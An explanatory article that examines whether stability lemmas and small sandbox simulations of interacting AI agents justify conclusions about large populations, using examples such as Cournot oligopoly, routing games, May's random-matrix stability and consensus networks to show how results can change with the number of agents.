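# What small simulations of interacting AI agents can show about large populations

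## The inference from a few agents to many

A multi-agent simulation is a model of several decision-makers that react to one another. Economists, ecologists and computer scientists have long used such models to study how individual choices produce group behaviour, such as a price or a traffic jam. In the newest kind, the decision-makers are AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that read what has happened, choose an action and carry it out without a person approving each step. Researchers place a few of them, often between 2 and 50, in a closed test environment with fixed rules and record what the group does. This set-up is called a sandbox simulation, and the number of interacting agents in it is its population size, N.

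Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that commercial chatbots serve billions of users but don't form a society, because the copies don't influence one another over time. They argue that this is changing as agents turn from personal assistants into networked actors that trade, negotiate and post on shared platforms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "Multi-Agent Stability" among its principles because agents that interact can create feedback loops and cascades, which can produce failures in a population even if every agent in it passed its own safety tests.

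Researchers cannot study a market of a million agents in a laboratory before it exists. Most of the evidence about such populations therefore comes from small groups, often combined with a mathematical proof, and it is unclear how much of that evidence applies to large populations.

### Agents, update rules and equilibria

Suppose seven software agents arrange meetings for their owners, and each has to write dates either day first or month first. Neither format is better, but the agents do best if they all use the same one, since 3/4 may mean April or March. Each agent looks at the last message from every agent, including itself, and uses the format that most of them used. This is an update rule, which determines an agent's next action from what it has seen. Nobody has written down the update rule of a language-model agent. The rule is however the model responds to the text it is given, and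 researchers learn about it by making the model choose many times.

The state of the system is all the information the update rules use at a given moment, in this case the format that each of the seven agents used last. An equilibrium, or fixed point, is a state that the update rules leave unchanged. The date-writers have two equilibria, one in which all of them write the day first and one in which all of them write the month first. Any other state lasts one round. For example, if four agents wrote the day first and three wrote the month first, all seven write the day first in the next round.

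Suppose everyone writes the day first, and then two agents mistakenly write the month first. Five of the seven latest messages still have the day first, so the whole group returns to day first in the next round. The equilibrium is therefore locally stable, which means that a system started near it returns to it. It is not globally stable, because the group does not reach it from every starting state. A group with four month-first agents ends at the other equilibrium. The set of starting states that lead to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. The basin of "all day first" contains every state with at least four day-first agents, and the remaining states belong to the basin of "all month first".

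A stability lemma is a proved statement that, under listed assumptions, a system started near an equilibrium (or anywhere, if the stability is global) returns to it. The proof for the date-writers takes a line or two. Proofs of published lemmas need more advanced tools, such as eigenvalue tests and Lyapunov functions, but the lemmas have the same form.

### The usual study

Many papers on AI populations combine a stability lemma with a sandbox simulation. They report either a convergence plot, which shows some measured quantity leveling off over time, or a score for the last part of each run (one execution of the simulation from one starting state), and then draw a conclusion about populations. Papers differ a good deal in how well these parts fit together, and three from 2026 show the range.

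Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, study agents that form teams to answer questions. They call a division into teams stable if no agent would rather join another team or work alone. Their first theorem guarantees that a stable division exists if the agents judge teams accurately enough and certain other conditions hold. In their game, an agent's margin of error must stay below about 0.04 on the scale of team values. The measured margins ranged from 0.14 to 0.22, so, as they acknowledge, the guarantee covers none of the models they tested.

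Guo and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives a minimum probability of stability based on how consistently an agent answers when asked the same thing twice. For their six agents, the minimum is 35 percent. That figure uses an estimate from the experiments, 0.90, for one factor. Using the theorem's lower bound for that factor instead would reduce the minimum to about 15 percent. With the best of their prompts, the agents reached a stable division in 73.2 percent of 400 runs, each limited to 30 rounds. They take this as support for the theory, but the test is mild because any result above 35 percent would have passed. They also write that a two-level hierarchy of teams "would maintain stability" in systems with hundreds of agents, but they report no experiment on it.

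The theorem in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) holds for any finite number of agents. It applies when the same agents repeat a game without end. If each agent learns from past play what the others are likely to do, and responds well to what it has learned, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. The theorem assumes, among other things, that every agent observes every action and starts with a finite list of the others' possible strategies, which includes the strategies they actually use.

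Kang ran two copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five games, with 20 runs per game, and scored rounds 190 to 200. In one experiment, the prompt described a cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect it from the other. Agents that used the theorem's reasoning procedure kept to the pattern in at least 99.5 percent of the scored rounds, while the same model with simpler prompting never kept to it. When the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations, the figure for the theorem's procedure fell to between 73 and 79 percent. The paper concludes that "strategic stability in AI-mediated markets can emerge" from the reasoning abilities of present models. Its theorem covers any finite number of agents, but its experiments tested only two at a time.

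*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proves that a society of N humans and AI agents, each with several variables of its own, has exactly one equilibrium, which is globally stable, under a condition on how strongly they influence one another. The paper's simulation tracks four aggregates (human viability, AI development, governance and conflict) rather than individual agents. From a grid of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 percent ended in coexistence, 40.5 percent in domination by AI and 7.0 percent in a state of low benefit for both. A globally stable equilibrium would lead every starting point to the same outcome, so the theorem does not describe the simulated system. Chakraborty partly acknowledges this, calling the numerical work a set of stress tests on a stylized model and saying he expects several equilibria where the theorem's condition fails.

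Other studies run the simulation without a lemma. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw on a shared pool of money for up to twelve rounds. The money they leave doubles after each round, up to a ceiling, but the pool collapses if they leave too little. Borah ran each version of the game five times with each of eleven models. When one agent could move last, in some versions with the right to take everything left, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds fell by 64.9 percent on average. Borah uses the term "LLM societies" in the title but writes in the limitations section that the effects of larger societies and longer horizons remain unexplored, so citing the study as evidence about large populations goes beyond what Borah claims.

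Groups stay this small mostly because of cost. Every choice by a language-model agent requires at least one call to the model, and the number of calls grows faster than the number of agents. To check one division into teams, Guo and colleagues ask each of six agents about five alternatives, which makes 30 queries. The same check would take 9,900 queries with a hundred agents and nearly a million with a thousand. Larger groups also took longer to settle, averaging 28.3 rounds with ten agents and 11.4 with six. Cost is not the only reason for small groups, since Borah chose four agents to match an earlier experiment with human subjects. Much larger simulations are the exception, though Lee and colleagues cite one with 10,000 agents.

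### The three steps of the inference

To get from a lemma and a levelling curve to a conclusion about a large population, one needs three things to be true:

1. The lemma's assumptions hold for the agents in the simulation.
2. The curve levels off because the system has reached the lemma's equilibrium.
3. Nothing that matters to the lemma or to the curve changes as N grows.

Whether the assumptions hold has to be measured, and Guo and colleagues deserve credit for measuring it even though the result went against their first theorem. Other papers avoid the problem by simulating the equations themselves, as Nagaraj (2026) does for five and ten coupled models in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*. The assumptions hold by construction in such a simulation, so it does not show whether they hold for any trained model, and Nagaraj says that he does not test this.

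A middle way is to fit an equation to recorded behaviour and prove something about the equation. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) does this for a population of language-model agents, proving that the fitted equation has one globally attracting fixed point. The proof requires a particular number to be below 1. The estimate is 0.904, but its interval runs from 0.783 to 1.021, so the data do not quite settle whether the requirement is met. The paper adds that its result rules out two rival stable outcomes in the fitted equation but "not in the actual LLM process".

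A flat curve has several possible causes. The system may have reached some other equilibrium, or it may be drifting too slowly for the drift to show before the run ends. The measured quantity may also be too coarse to tell two equilibria apart. One of Kang's scores counts any equilibrium play as a success, so in the prisoner's dilemma a perfect 100 percent is compatible with steady cooperation and with steady betrayal. (Kang says so, and uses a stricter score as well.)

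The assumption that nothing changes with N usually goes unstated, and it can fail in very simple systems. Suppose the date-writers are arranged in a circle, and each reads its own last message and those of the three agents on either side. With seven agents, everyone still reads everyone, and the group agrees after one round whatever formats they start with. With eight, the group can split permanently. If four neighbours in a row write the day first and the other four write the month first, each agent sees four messages in its own format and three in the other, so nobody changes. With 800 agents, any pattern made of blocks of four or more will last. The local lemma still holds at all these sizes, because full agreement is locally stable and up to three slips are corrected in one round. But it doesn't follow that a large population will come to agree, and no number of runs with seven agents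 would have revealed this. The critical group size, the N at which the kind of collective outcome changes, is eight.

In Borah's game, the incentives depend on the number of agents, N. An agent that takes three dollars more from the pool gains one point and loses its own share of what it took, which is 3/N points. With four agents, the net gain within the round is 0.25 points. Under the same formula, it is 0.97 with a hundred agents, while with two agents taking more is a loss. In Kang's theorem, the number of possibilities an agent must consider grows with the number of opponents. If an opponent may follow any of five strategies, an agent with one opponent needs a list of five entries to be sure of including the true one. With ten such opponents, it needs a list of nearly ten million combinations. Lee and colleagues expect that a turn-taking protocol that works for a few agents may also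 break down at scale, once some of them learn to get ahead of others by flooding the channel.

N does not always matter. If every date-writer reads every message, the group agrees after one round at any odd N, so a simulation of seven is a good guide to a group of several thousand. But researchers have to show that N does not matter for the system they are studying.

### Four kinds of claim

"These agents reach a stable state" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

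The claim may mean only that the outcome can happen. One well-documented run is enough to show that for a group of the same size. Kang's "can emerge" is a claim of this kind, but it refers to markets with more than two participants, and a result from two agents shows only what can happen in pairs.

Or it may mean that the outcome usually happens at the tested size. Showing this takes many runs from varied starting states and a count of every ending, which Chakraborty's grid supplies for its four aggregates. Even if all of 20 independent runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If all of five succeed, it could be as high as 45 percent. More runs would narrow these ranges, but only for groups of the same size.

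A claim that the effect grows or shrinks with N needs a size sweep, a series of simulations that differ only in N. Guo and colleagues ran a short one, and the share of stable runs fell from 82.3 percent with four agents to 73.2 with six, 64.8 with eight and 57.2 with ten. This is real evidence of a decline, but part of the decline may come from the 30-round limit, after which a run counts as unstable. The average run with ten agents took 28.3 rounds. Stability also doesn't always mean success. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the output of very large groups can become steadier because the groups fail consistently.

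The most ambitious claim, a prediction of what will happen at a stated large N, needs either runs near that size or a theory, with checked assumptions, of how the system changes with N. The sweep by Guo and colleagues shows that a short range of sizes can settle little. They summarize their results from six agents upward with the formula 1.9/√N, which would make 9.5 percent of runs stable at 400 agents. Their second theorem, extended to 400 agents using their proposed growth rate, guarantees only about 0.2 percent. The true share could be almost anywhere above that. For populations this large they recommend a two-level hierarchy, which is a different system that they did not run at any size.

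## What a stability lemma proves, and how its conditions depend on the number of agents

Researchers prove most stability lemmas either by calculating whether small disturbances near the equilibrium grow or shrink, or by finding a quantity that decreases along every path the system can take. Both methods work for any number of agents, so a lemma can correctly be stated "for any N". But the lemma also has conditions, and a condition that is easy to meet with five agents may be impossible to meet with five hundred.

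### Eigenvalues

Suppose N agents are at an equilibrium in which each chooses a number, such as a price. If they all move slightly away from it, each agent's deviation in the next round is very nearly a weighted sum of all the agents' current deviations. The weights form a table with N rows and N columns, called the Jacobian. The entry in row 3 and column 7 is how much agent 3's next action changes per unit of change in agent 7's current action.

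Some patterns of deviation, such as "everyone too high by the same amount", may keep their shape from round to round and change only in size. The factor by which such a pattern grows or shrinks in one round is an eigenvalue of the table. If every eigenvalue, real or complex, has an absolute value below 1, all small disturbances die out and the equilibrium is locally stable. A single eigenvalue with an absolute value above 1 makes the equilibrium unstable, because almost any disturbance contains some of the pattern that grows. In models where agents adjust continuously instead of in rounds, the eigenvalues give growth rates, which must all be negative for the equilibrium to be stable.

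The number of agents can affect the result in several ways. Each added agent makes the table larger. The entries may also change, since an agent that reads more messages may give each one less weight. The equilibrium may move as N grows, which changes the entries again.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) applies this test to an equation for the average behaviour of language-model agents. But nobody can write down the Jacobian of a language model. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) derives an exact threshold for a simple linear model of agents whose errors get corrected after a delay. According to its limitations section, applying the threshold to a real loop of language models would require identifying the equilibrium and the Jacobian independently.

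### Lyapunov functions

The other method uses a Lyapunov function instead of a table of weights. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, computed from the state of the system, that is lowest at the equilibrium and falls at every step taken from any other state. It works like the height of a ball in a bowl, which keeps falling until the ball reaches the bottom. If such a function exists, then under some technical conditions the equilibrium is globally stable.

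For the seven date-writers, this quantity is the number of agents using the less common format. It drops to zero in one round from any state, which proves that the group always reaches agreement. With eight date-writers in a circle, each reading seven messages, this number can stay at four forever.

When agents choose numbers, the usual candidate is the sum of their squared deviations from their equilibrium values. Each agent's tendency to return to its equilibrium makes the sum fall, while the influence of other agents can make it rise. With N agents, the calculation has N self-correction terms and N(N−1) terms for the influence of one agent on another. If none of these influences weakens as agents join, a proof that assumes the worst about every influence needs each agent's self-correction to grow in proportion to N−1.

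A Lyapunov proof gives a sufficient condition for stability, so a system that fails the condition may still be stable, and a better Lyapunov function may later prove that it is. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), which covers a single AI agent in a feedback loop, describes its condition as conservative for this reason. It also warns that the bounds it assumes may be hard to verify for language models. It leaves systems of several agents to future work, partly because the condition may then depend on quantities that different agents control.

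### Firms that correct the same mistake together

An equilibrium can lose its stability just because more agents join, as in Cournot's 1838 model of competing firms. The firms sell the same good, each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. A firm that takes the others' output as given earns most by subtracting that output from 90 and producing half the remainder. In equilibrium, each of the N firms produces 90/(N+1) units, which is 30 with two firms and 18 with four.

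The firms now play in rounds, each choosing the best reply to what the others produced in the round before. If total output in one round is Q, the N best replies add up to 45N − [(N−1)/2]Q in the next. Each round therefore multiplies the deviation of total output from its equilibrium value by −(N−1)/2, which is the decisive eigenvalue. The other N−1 eigenvalues, which govern the differences between firms, all equal 1/2, so those differences halve every round whatever N is.

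Suppose total output starts 4 units too high:

| Firms | Decisive eigenvalue | Deviation at start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | +4 | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | +4 | −4 | +4 | −4 |
| 4 | −1.5 | +4 | −6 | +9 | −13.5 |

With two firms, output converges to the equilibrium. With three it oscillates forever, and with four it moves further from the equilibrium each round. When the market is oversupplied, each firm cuts back as if no other firm would. With four firms, the first round of cuts adds up to 10 units, when 4 would have been enough to reach the equilibrium.

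Economists associate this result with Theocharis, who published it around 1960, although the Swedish economist Palander had already given the argument in 1939. Palander's condition is more general. If a firm changes its output by f′ units for each one-unit change in the others' total output, the equilibrium is stable only when (N−1) times the size of f′ is below 1. In the example, f′ is −1/2.

The linear calculation shows that four firms leave the equilibrium, but it can't show where they end up because it ignores that outputs cannot fall below zero. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz add this restriction in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*. With more than four firms that have equal costs, the market ends in a two-round cycle in which all firms produce nothing in one round and each produces a monopolist's output (45 units in the example) in the next. The only exceptions are starting states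 with exactly the equilibrium total output. For five firms that total is 75, and any error in it doubles every round.

Suppose instead that each firm moves only a fraction a of the way from its present output to its best reply. The eigenvalue that determines stability becomes 1 − a(N+1)/2, which stays above −1 only if a is below 4/(N+1). This limit is 1.33 for two firms, so any fraction up to a full step is stable. The limit falls to 0.36 for ten firms and 0.04 for a hundred.

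A sandbox simulation of five firms that each move halfway would settle, since the limit for five is 0.67. With seven firms the limit is exactly 0.5, so the oscillation never dies out, and with eight or more the firms move away from the equilibrium. The five-firm runs would show no sign of this, because their deviation halves in every round.

Smaller steps restore stability but slow the firms' adjustment. With a hundred firms and the step size a just under its limit, the differences between firms take about 35 rounds to halve, compared with one round for two firms taking full steps.

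### Objections to the Cournot result

McManus and Quandt replied in 1961 that the instability came from the adjustment rule. They let each firm change its output continuously, at a speed proportional to the gap between its best reply and its current output. The classical Cournot equilibrium is then stable for any number of firms and any adjustment speeds. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) recount the exchange in *Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets*.

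The two results are compatible because continuous adjustment amounts to taking infinitely small steps, and an infinitely small a is below 4/(N+1) however large N is. If all firms have the same speed k, total output returns to equilibrium at the rate k(N+1)/2. This correction gets stronger as firms join, which is why firms that revise their plans at fixed intervals overshoot once there are enough of them. Fisher, who analysed the problem in the same year, wrote that "the tendency to instability does rise with the number of sellers", to which Villanova and colleagues add "whatever that means". It could mean that the largest safe step shrinks as N grows.

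Language-model agents usually read what has happened and then act, often at the same moment as others. This is closer to Theocharis's rule than to McManus and Quandt's, so applying a continuous-time lemma to AI agents requires a further argument that their steps are small enough.

Puu (2008), in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases*, objects to adding firms while assuming that every unit costs the same to make. Under that assumption, each firm could produce without limit, so every new firm is potentially as large as the whole market. To compare a few large firms with many small ones, Puu gives each firm a capacity that shrinks as the number of firms grows, and the equilibrium then stays stable. Without capacity limits, changing the demand curve does little to stabilize the equilibrium. When customers spend a fixed sum, four firms oscillate and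 five are unstable, one more firm in each case than in the original result.

Another possible cause of the instability is the assumption that all firms follow the same rule. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) drops this assumption and finds that the stable range of parameters may grow as competitors join. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) has simple and more sophisticated decision rules compete with each other, and finds Theocharis's threshold "quite robust". If the more sophisticated rule costs something to use, adding firms leads to chaos, meaning fluctuations that never settle or repeat. Mixing rules can therefore help, but the effect depends a good deal on which rules are mixed. A population of copies of one model with one prompt is closer to the case where all firms follow the same rule.

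### Overshooting in learning algorithms

Algorithms that learn gradually can overshoot too, and they may be a better model of AI agents than firms that reply only to the last round. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies drivers who choose between two roads. The travel time on each road is proportional to its traffic. After every round, all drivers update their choice with multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm that makes them less likely to pick the slower road next time.

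Let b be the share of drivers on the first road in equilibrium, N the total traffic (which the paper treats as the size of the population) and ε the learning rate. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies a deviation by 1 − Lb(1−b), where L is N ln(1/(1−ε)), or roughly Nε when ε is small. The equilibrium is stable only while L is below 2/(b(1−b)), which is 8 for two equal roads and about 9.5 if the equilibrium split is 70 to 30. With equal roads and a learning rate of 1 percent, traffic must stay below about 796 of the paper's normalised units. A lower learning rate raises this traffic limit but doesn't remove it.

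Beyond the limit, drivers on two equal roads end up switching back and forth. At L = 20, the first road carries 0.7 percent of the traffic in one round and 99.3 percent in the next, and the average cost is nearly twice the equilibrium cost. If the roads differ, adding enough traffic always makes the system chaotic. Yet the share of traffic on each road, averaged over time, converges exactly to its equilibrium value, so a graph of the running average would level off there even though the traffic never settles.

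Routing games also show that a Lyapunov function for one update rule may be useless for another, even if the game is the same. These games have a potential function whose single lowest point is the equilibrium. Many convergence proofs use this function because it falls when drivers shift in small steps. With heavy traffic, the steps become so large that drivers overshoot the lowest point and the potential rises again.

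*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends the results to a much larger family of learning algorithms. It also describes cases in which the equilibrium passes the eigenvalue test, but drivers converge to it only from some starting points and behave chaotically from others. The test is still correct in these cases because it covers only small disturbances.

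As in Puu's objection, the result depends on what stays fixed, which here is the width of the roads as traffic grows. If the roads widened in proportion to the traffic, L would not change and neither would the stability of the equilibrium.

### Coupled AI models

Nagaraj gives a stability condition for K coupled AI models, where K is the paper's letter for N. Each model has an adjustable quantity that returns to a reference value at a rate α, its self-damping. It also responds to the other models' quantities with a coupling strength γ, according to a matrix A that records which models influence which. A pattern of deviations with eigenvalue ν in this matrix dies out at the rate α + γν. If the lowest eigenvalue is negative, the system is therefore stable only when γ is less than α divided by that eigenvalue's absolute value.

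In Nagaraj's equation, a positive entry in A means that one model's quantity falls when another's rises. Cournot firms react this way, and setting α to 1 and γ to 1/2 gives the result of McManus and Quandt. A negative entry means that the two quantities move in the same direction, as when bidders raise their offers because others do.

The paper considers only matrices with no negative entries whose rows each sum to 1, so every model divides a fixed amount of attention among the others. The same eigenvalue calculation also works for other matrices. The thresholds compared below are for a self-damping of 0.1.

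| Who influences whom | Lowest eigenvalue | Largest stable coupling, K = 5 | Largest stable coupling, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, entries of 1/(K−1) | −1/(K−1) | 0.40 | 9.9 |
| Two neighbours in a ring, entries of 1/2 | −0.81 at K = 5, −1 at K = 100 | 0.124 | 0.10 |
| One hub linked to all others, rows adding up to 1 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Everyone, entries of 1 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Everyone, entries of −1 | −(K−1) | 0.025 | 0.001 |

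The three all-to-all systems follow the same formula, but adding agents makes one more stable, leaves another unchanged and makes the third much less stable. In the third, each model would be stable alone, but it receives K−1 pushes in the same direction and has only its self-damping to resist them.

Nagaraj tested the formula by simulating the equations with five models. The estimated thresholds were 0.404 for the all-to-all system with divided attention, 0.120 for the ring and 0.100 for the hub, all very close to the predictions. Nagaraj notes that the comparison of the three patterns covers only this size.

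The hub system also shows that the coupling limit a proof guarantees can fall as N grows even when the true limit stays the same. At K = 5, the paper's Lyapunov function proves stability only up to a coupling of 0.08, though the true limit is 0.10. From the paper's formula, the proven limit at K = 100 would be about 0.02, while the true limit would still be 0.10. Judging by the Lyapunov condition alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that large hub systems tolerate much less coupling than small ones.

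### Random influences

In most real systems, nobody knows the matrix. In a short 1972 article, *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, Robert May asked what happens if its entries are random. Gardner and Ashby had run computer studies of randomly connected systems with 4, 7 and 10 variables, and suggested from the trend that large systems stay stable up to a critical level of connection and then suddenly become unstable. May examined the same question mathematically for a large number of variables.

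May was thinking of ecosystems, so the variables are species. S is the number of species, C is the probability that any two interact, σ is the standard deviation of interaction strength, and d is the strength with which each species limits itself. Jacquet (2016) summarises the result as saying that the system can be stable only if σ√(SC) is below d. According to the Allesina Lab, an ecology research group, large systems of this type are almost surely stable below this threshold and almost surely unstable above it.

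With σ = 0.2, C = 0.5 and d = 1, the threshold is 50 species. The left-hand side is 0.63 for 20 species and 2.0 for 200. This assumes that C stays the same, so that a species in the larger system interacts with ten times as many others. If each species instead interacts with ten others on average whatever the size of the system, SC is always 10 and the left-hand side stays at 0.63.

Ecologists have argued about such assumptions ever since, because large ecosystems do exist. Hastings reports in *Stability of large complex systems* that Lyapunov stability increases with complexity if interactions weaken in a reasonable way as the system grows. Allesina and Tang (2012) show that networks of predators and prey can be arbitrarily large and still stable if each predator is tightly coupled to its prey. The influences in such pairs have opposite signs, which May's random matrix would not usually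 produce.

*Complex systems in ecology* (Akjouj, 2024) lists the argument's assumptions, including an equilibrium in which every species survives and interactions complex enough to count as random. Copies of one AI model probably wouldn't influence one another at random. If they mostly reinforce one another, their influences no longer partly cancel, and the combined effect grows roughly in proportion to N instead of √N. The last row of the table above shows the extreme case.

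### Random games with many players

Something similar happens when the agents learn. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, draw all of a game's payoffs at random and then keep them fixed. Each player scores every action by how well it would have done in the past, and prefers actions with high scores. Old results fade from the scores at a certain rate, and the system's behaviour depends largely on this rate divided by how strongly the players favour high scores.

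If the payoffs of different players are unrelated, learning settles at a unique fixed point only when that ratio is above √(e(p−1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.72. The minimum ratio is 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.4 for a hundred. A hundred players would therefore have to forget roughly ten times as fast as two players do, or respond about a tenth as strongly to differences between the actions' scores. In competitive games, the unstable region grows at about the same pace. Any fixed learning rule of this type falls inside that region once there are enough players, and most of the behavior there is chaotic.

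The theory behind these figures assumes that each player has a very large number of possible actions. Sanders and colleagues could check it only for two to five players, because a game with ten players and ten actions each needs a hundred billion random payoffs. With five players, they could simulate no more than four actions each. In those games, the theory predicted instability in a somewhat larger region than the simulations showed. They attribute the gap to the small number of actions, and in two-player games the match did improve as they added actions. The claim about many players therefore comes from a calculation that agrees reasonably well with small simulations, not from simulations of many players.

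### When links matter more than numbers

In those random games, every player's payoff depends on what all the others do. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* that having many agents does not necessarily make learning unstable if each agent plays only against its neighbours in a network. Their agents use Q-learning: they keep a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually choose actions with higher estimates. An exploration rate determines how often they try something else.

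Learning is guaranteed to converge to a unique equilibrium if the exploration rate exceeds a constant times the largest number of neighbours any agent has. The constant depends on the payoffs and is larger the more the interests of two linked agents coincide. It equals 1 in one of the test games, a variant of a game by Shapley. For that game, the guarantee requires an exploration rate above 2 in a ring of any size, because each agent has two neighbours, and above 14 if 15 agents are all linked to one another.

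This is only a sufficient condition, so Hussain and colleagues also searched for the lowest exploration rate at which learning converged from ten different starting points. This rate did not depend on the number of agents, N, in rings. It rose linearly with N in fully linked networks and more slowly in networks with one hub. If every link in a network is a zero-sum game, any exploration rate above zero is enough for convergence at any N.

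Weak links, like sparse ones, can keep a large population stable. An agent's payoff in this model is the sum of what it earns on all its links, so an agent with 99 neighbours has much more to gain or lose than an agent with two. If payoffs were averaged over links instead, the constant in the condition would shrink as 1/(N−1), and the exploration needed in a fully linked network would stop growing with the number of agents.

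Sparse networks can be worse than dense ones, because agreement on them can become much slower as the population grows. When agents each move towards their neighbours' values until all agree, the speed of agreement depends on the algebraic connectivity, a number computed from the list of links (*Large Language Models in the Loop*, 2026). This number is 0.38 for a ring of ten agents and 0.004 for a ring of a hundred. Agreement is stable in both rings, but it takes almost a hundred times as long in the larger one. If every agent is linked to every other, the algebraic connectivity equals the number of agents, so agreement gets faster as the population grows. *Scalability and Fragility in Bounded-Degree Consensus Networks* (Tegling, Middleton and Seron, 2019) shows that connectivity generally gets worse with size when each agent has a limited number of neighbours. The exceptions are expander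 networks, in which a few links per agent are enough to keep the whole population closely connected.

Adding agents can prevent agreement altogether, not just slow it. *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics* (2022) deals with agents that cannot set their value directly and control only how its acceleration changes, or a still higher derivative. If each agent has a limited number of neighbours and its control settings stay fixed, any rule of the standard type makes the network unstable beyond some finite number of agents, even if it brings a small network to agreement. Letting neighbourhoods grow with the network can be enough to prevent this, even if they grow more slowly than the network itself. More links per agent therefore help here, although they caused the problem in the network games. Agents that manage slow physical processes, such as stocks in a chain of warehouses, are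 probably closer to this case than agents that exchange messages.

### The test to put to a lemma

A reader can find out what a lemma implies for a large population by writing out its condition and checking whether each constant would keep its value if more agents joined. Step sizes and rates of forgetting often would, because they are properties of individual agents. Constants that describe the whole system, such as the norm of an interaction matrix or a bound on how strongly the joint update can react, need the most care because they often contain a sum over agents that the notation doesn't show.

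*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) models the spread of false claims by setting each agent's level of hallucination in the next round to a weighted sum of all the agents' current levels. Hallucinations die out if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights, in absolute value, is below 1. Whether this condition holds can depend on how the weights change with the number of agents, N. If each agent takes on a tenth of every other agent's level, the largest eigenvalue is (N−1)/10, which is 0.4 for five agents, 0.9 for ten and 1.1 for twelve. If each agent instead has a total susceptibility of 0.4, divided among the agents it reads, the largest eigenvalue is 0.4 for any N.

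Five agents behave identically under both assumptions, so an experiment with five agents cannot distinguish between the assumptions. That would require measuring how much one false message changes an agent's answer when it arrives with three other messages, and when it arrives with thirty. Without these measurements, a lemma stated for any N, but with a constant measured at N = 5, supports a conclusion only about five agents.

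## What a convergence plot measures, and the standards for reporting one

To make a convergence plot, a researcher has to choose what to measure, what counts as one unit of time, what condition ends a run, the maximum length of a run, where to start, and how to combine the runs. Any of these choices can produce a flat line even though the system has not reached the equilibrium in the proof.

### Flat lines from eight agents

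In the earlier example of eight date-writers in a circle, each agent reads every message except the one from the agent directly opposite. If five or more start with the same format, all eight use it from the next round on. If they start split four against four, each agent next uses the format that the agent opposite did not use, so the group stays evenly split forever.

Of the 256 possible starting states, 70 are evenly split. In 16 of these, no agent ever changes format. In the other 54, at least four agents change in every round, and all eight do if the formats around the circle are day, day, month, month, day, day, month, month. The share of day-first messages is 50 percent in every round in all 70 cases, so a plot of that share shows the same flat line whether the agents never change or keep changing. Counting how many agents changed since the last round would distinguish the two.

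The same problem arises with language-model agents. *Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) reports three regimes in more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages about mathematics questions and political statements: indifference, polarization and consensus. The average opinion is in the middle of the scale both when every agent is indifferent and when two equal camps hold opposite extremes. A plot of the average alone can't distinguish these two cases, but the spread of opinions would.

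The starting states matter just as much. Every run ends in agreement when all but one or two of the eight date-writers start with the same format, while 27 percent of runs never reach agreement when all eight start with random formats. The first result is correct, but it only restates that agreement is locally stable.

The order in which agents act can change the outcome. If the date-writers take turns instead of all writing at once, the first agent to switch in any of the 54 restless states makes the split five to three, and the rest follow. Only the 16 frozen states still fail, so the failure rate drops from 27 to 6 percent. For this reason, Li and Tao argue in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) that scheduling is part of the model, not an engineering detail. Their formal definition of a simulator has separate entries for the scheduler, the distribution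 of starting states and the mechanism that determines who sees what.

Averaging over runs can hide the result. In one example, seven date-writers start with random formats and all read one another, with day first counted as +1 and month first as −1. Every run reaches full agreement after one round, half of them at +1 and half at −1. The average over many runs starts at 0 and stays there, as it would if the groups had stayed divided. If the researcher instead takes the absolute value of each run's mean before averaging, the curve rises from 0.31 to 1 in one round.

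An average can also suggest a process that never took place. Suppose each group jumps from disagreement to agreement at a random moment, with a 5 percent chance in every round. The average over runs climbs smoothly to 64 percent after 20 rounds and 95 percent after 60, which looks like gradual persuasion, although no group was ever gradually persuaded. (Averaging over time has its own trap, as in the routing games whose running averages converge while the traffic stays chaotic.)

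*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* avoids both mistakes. Its agents play the naming game, in which two agents drawn at random each pick a word and score points if the words match. The plots show individual runs and a separate average for the runs that ended on each of the two words. Bars underneath show the share of runs that ended on each word.

### Two stopping rules

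A convergence criterion is the rule for deciding when a run has settled. In that naming-game study, a run has converged once at least 98 percent of the last 3N interactions have succeeded. If this never happens, the run ends after 1,000 rounds of N interactions each.

Measuring time in rounds of N interactions puts groups of different sizes on the same scale, because each agent takes part in two interactions per round on average. If time were counted in single interactions instead, the same thousand interactions would amount to 42 rounds for 24 agents but only a tenth of a round for 10,000. About four in five of the 10,000 agents would not have acted yet, so their curve would be nearly flat.

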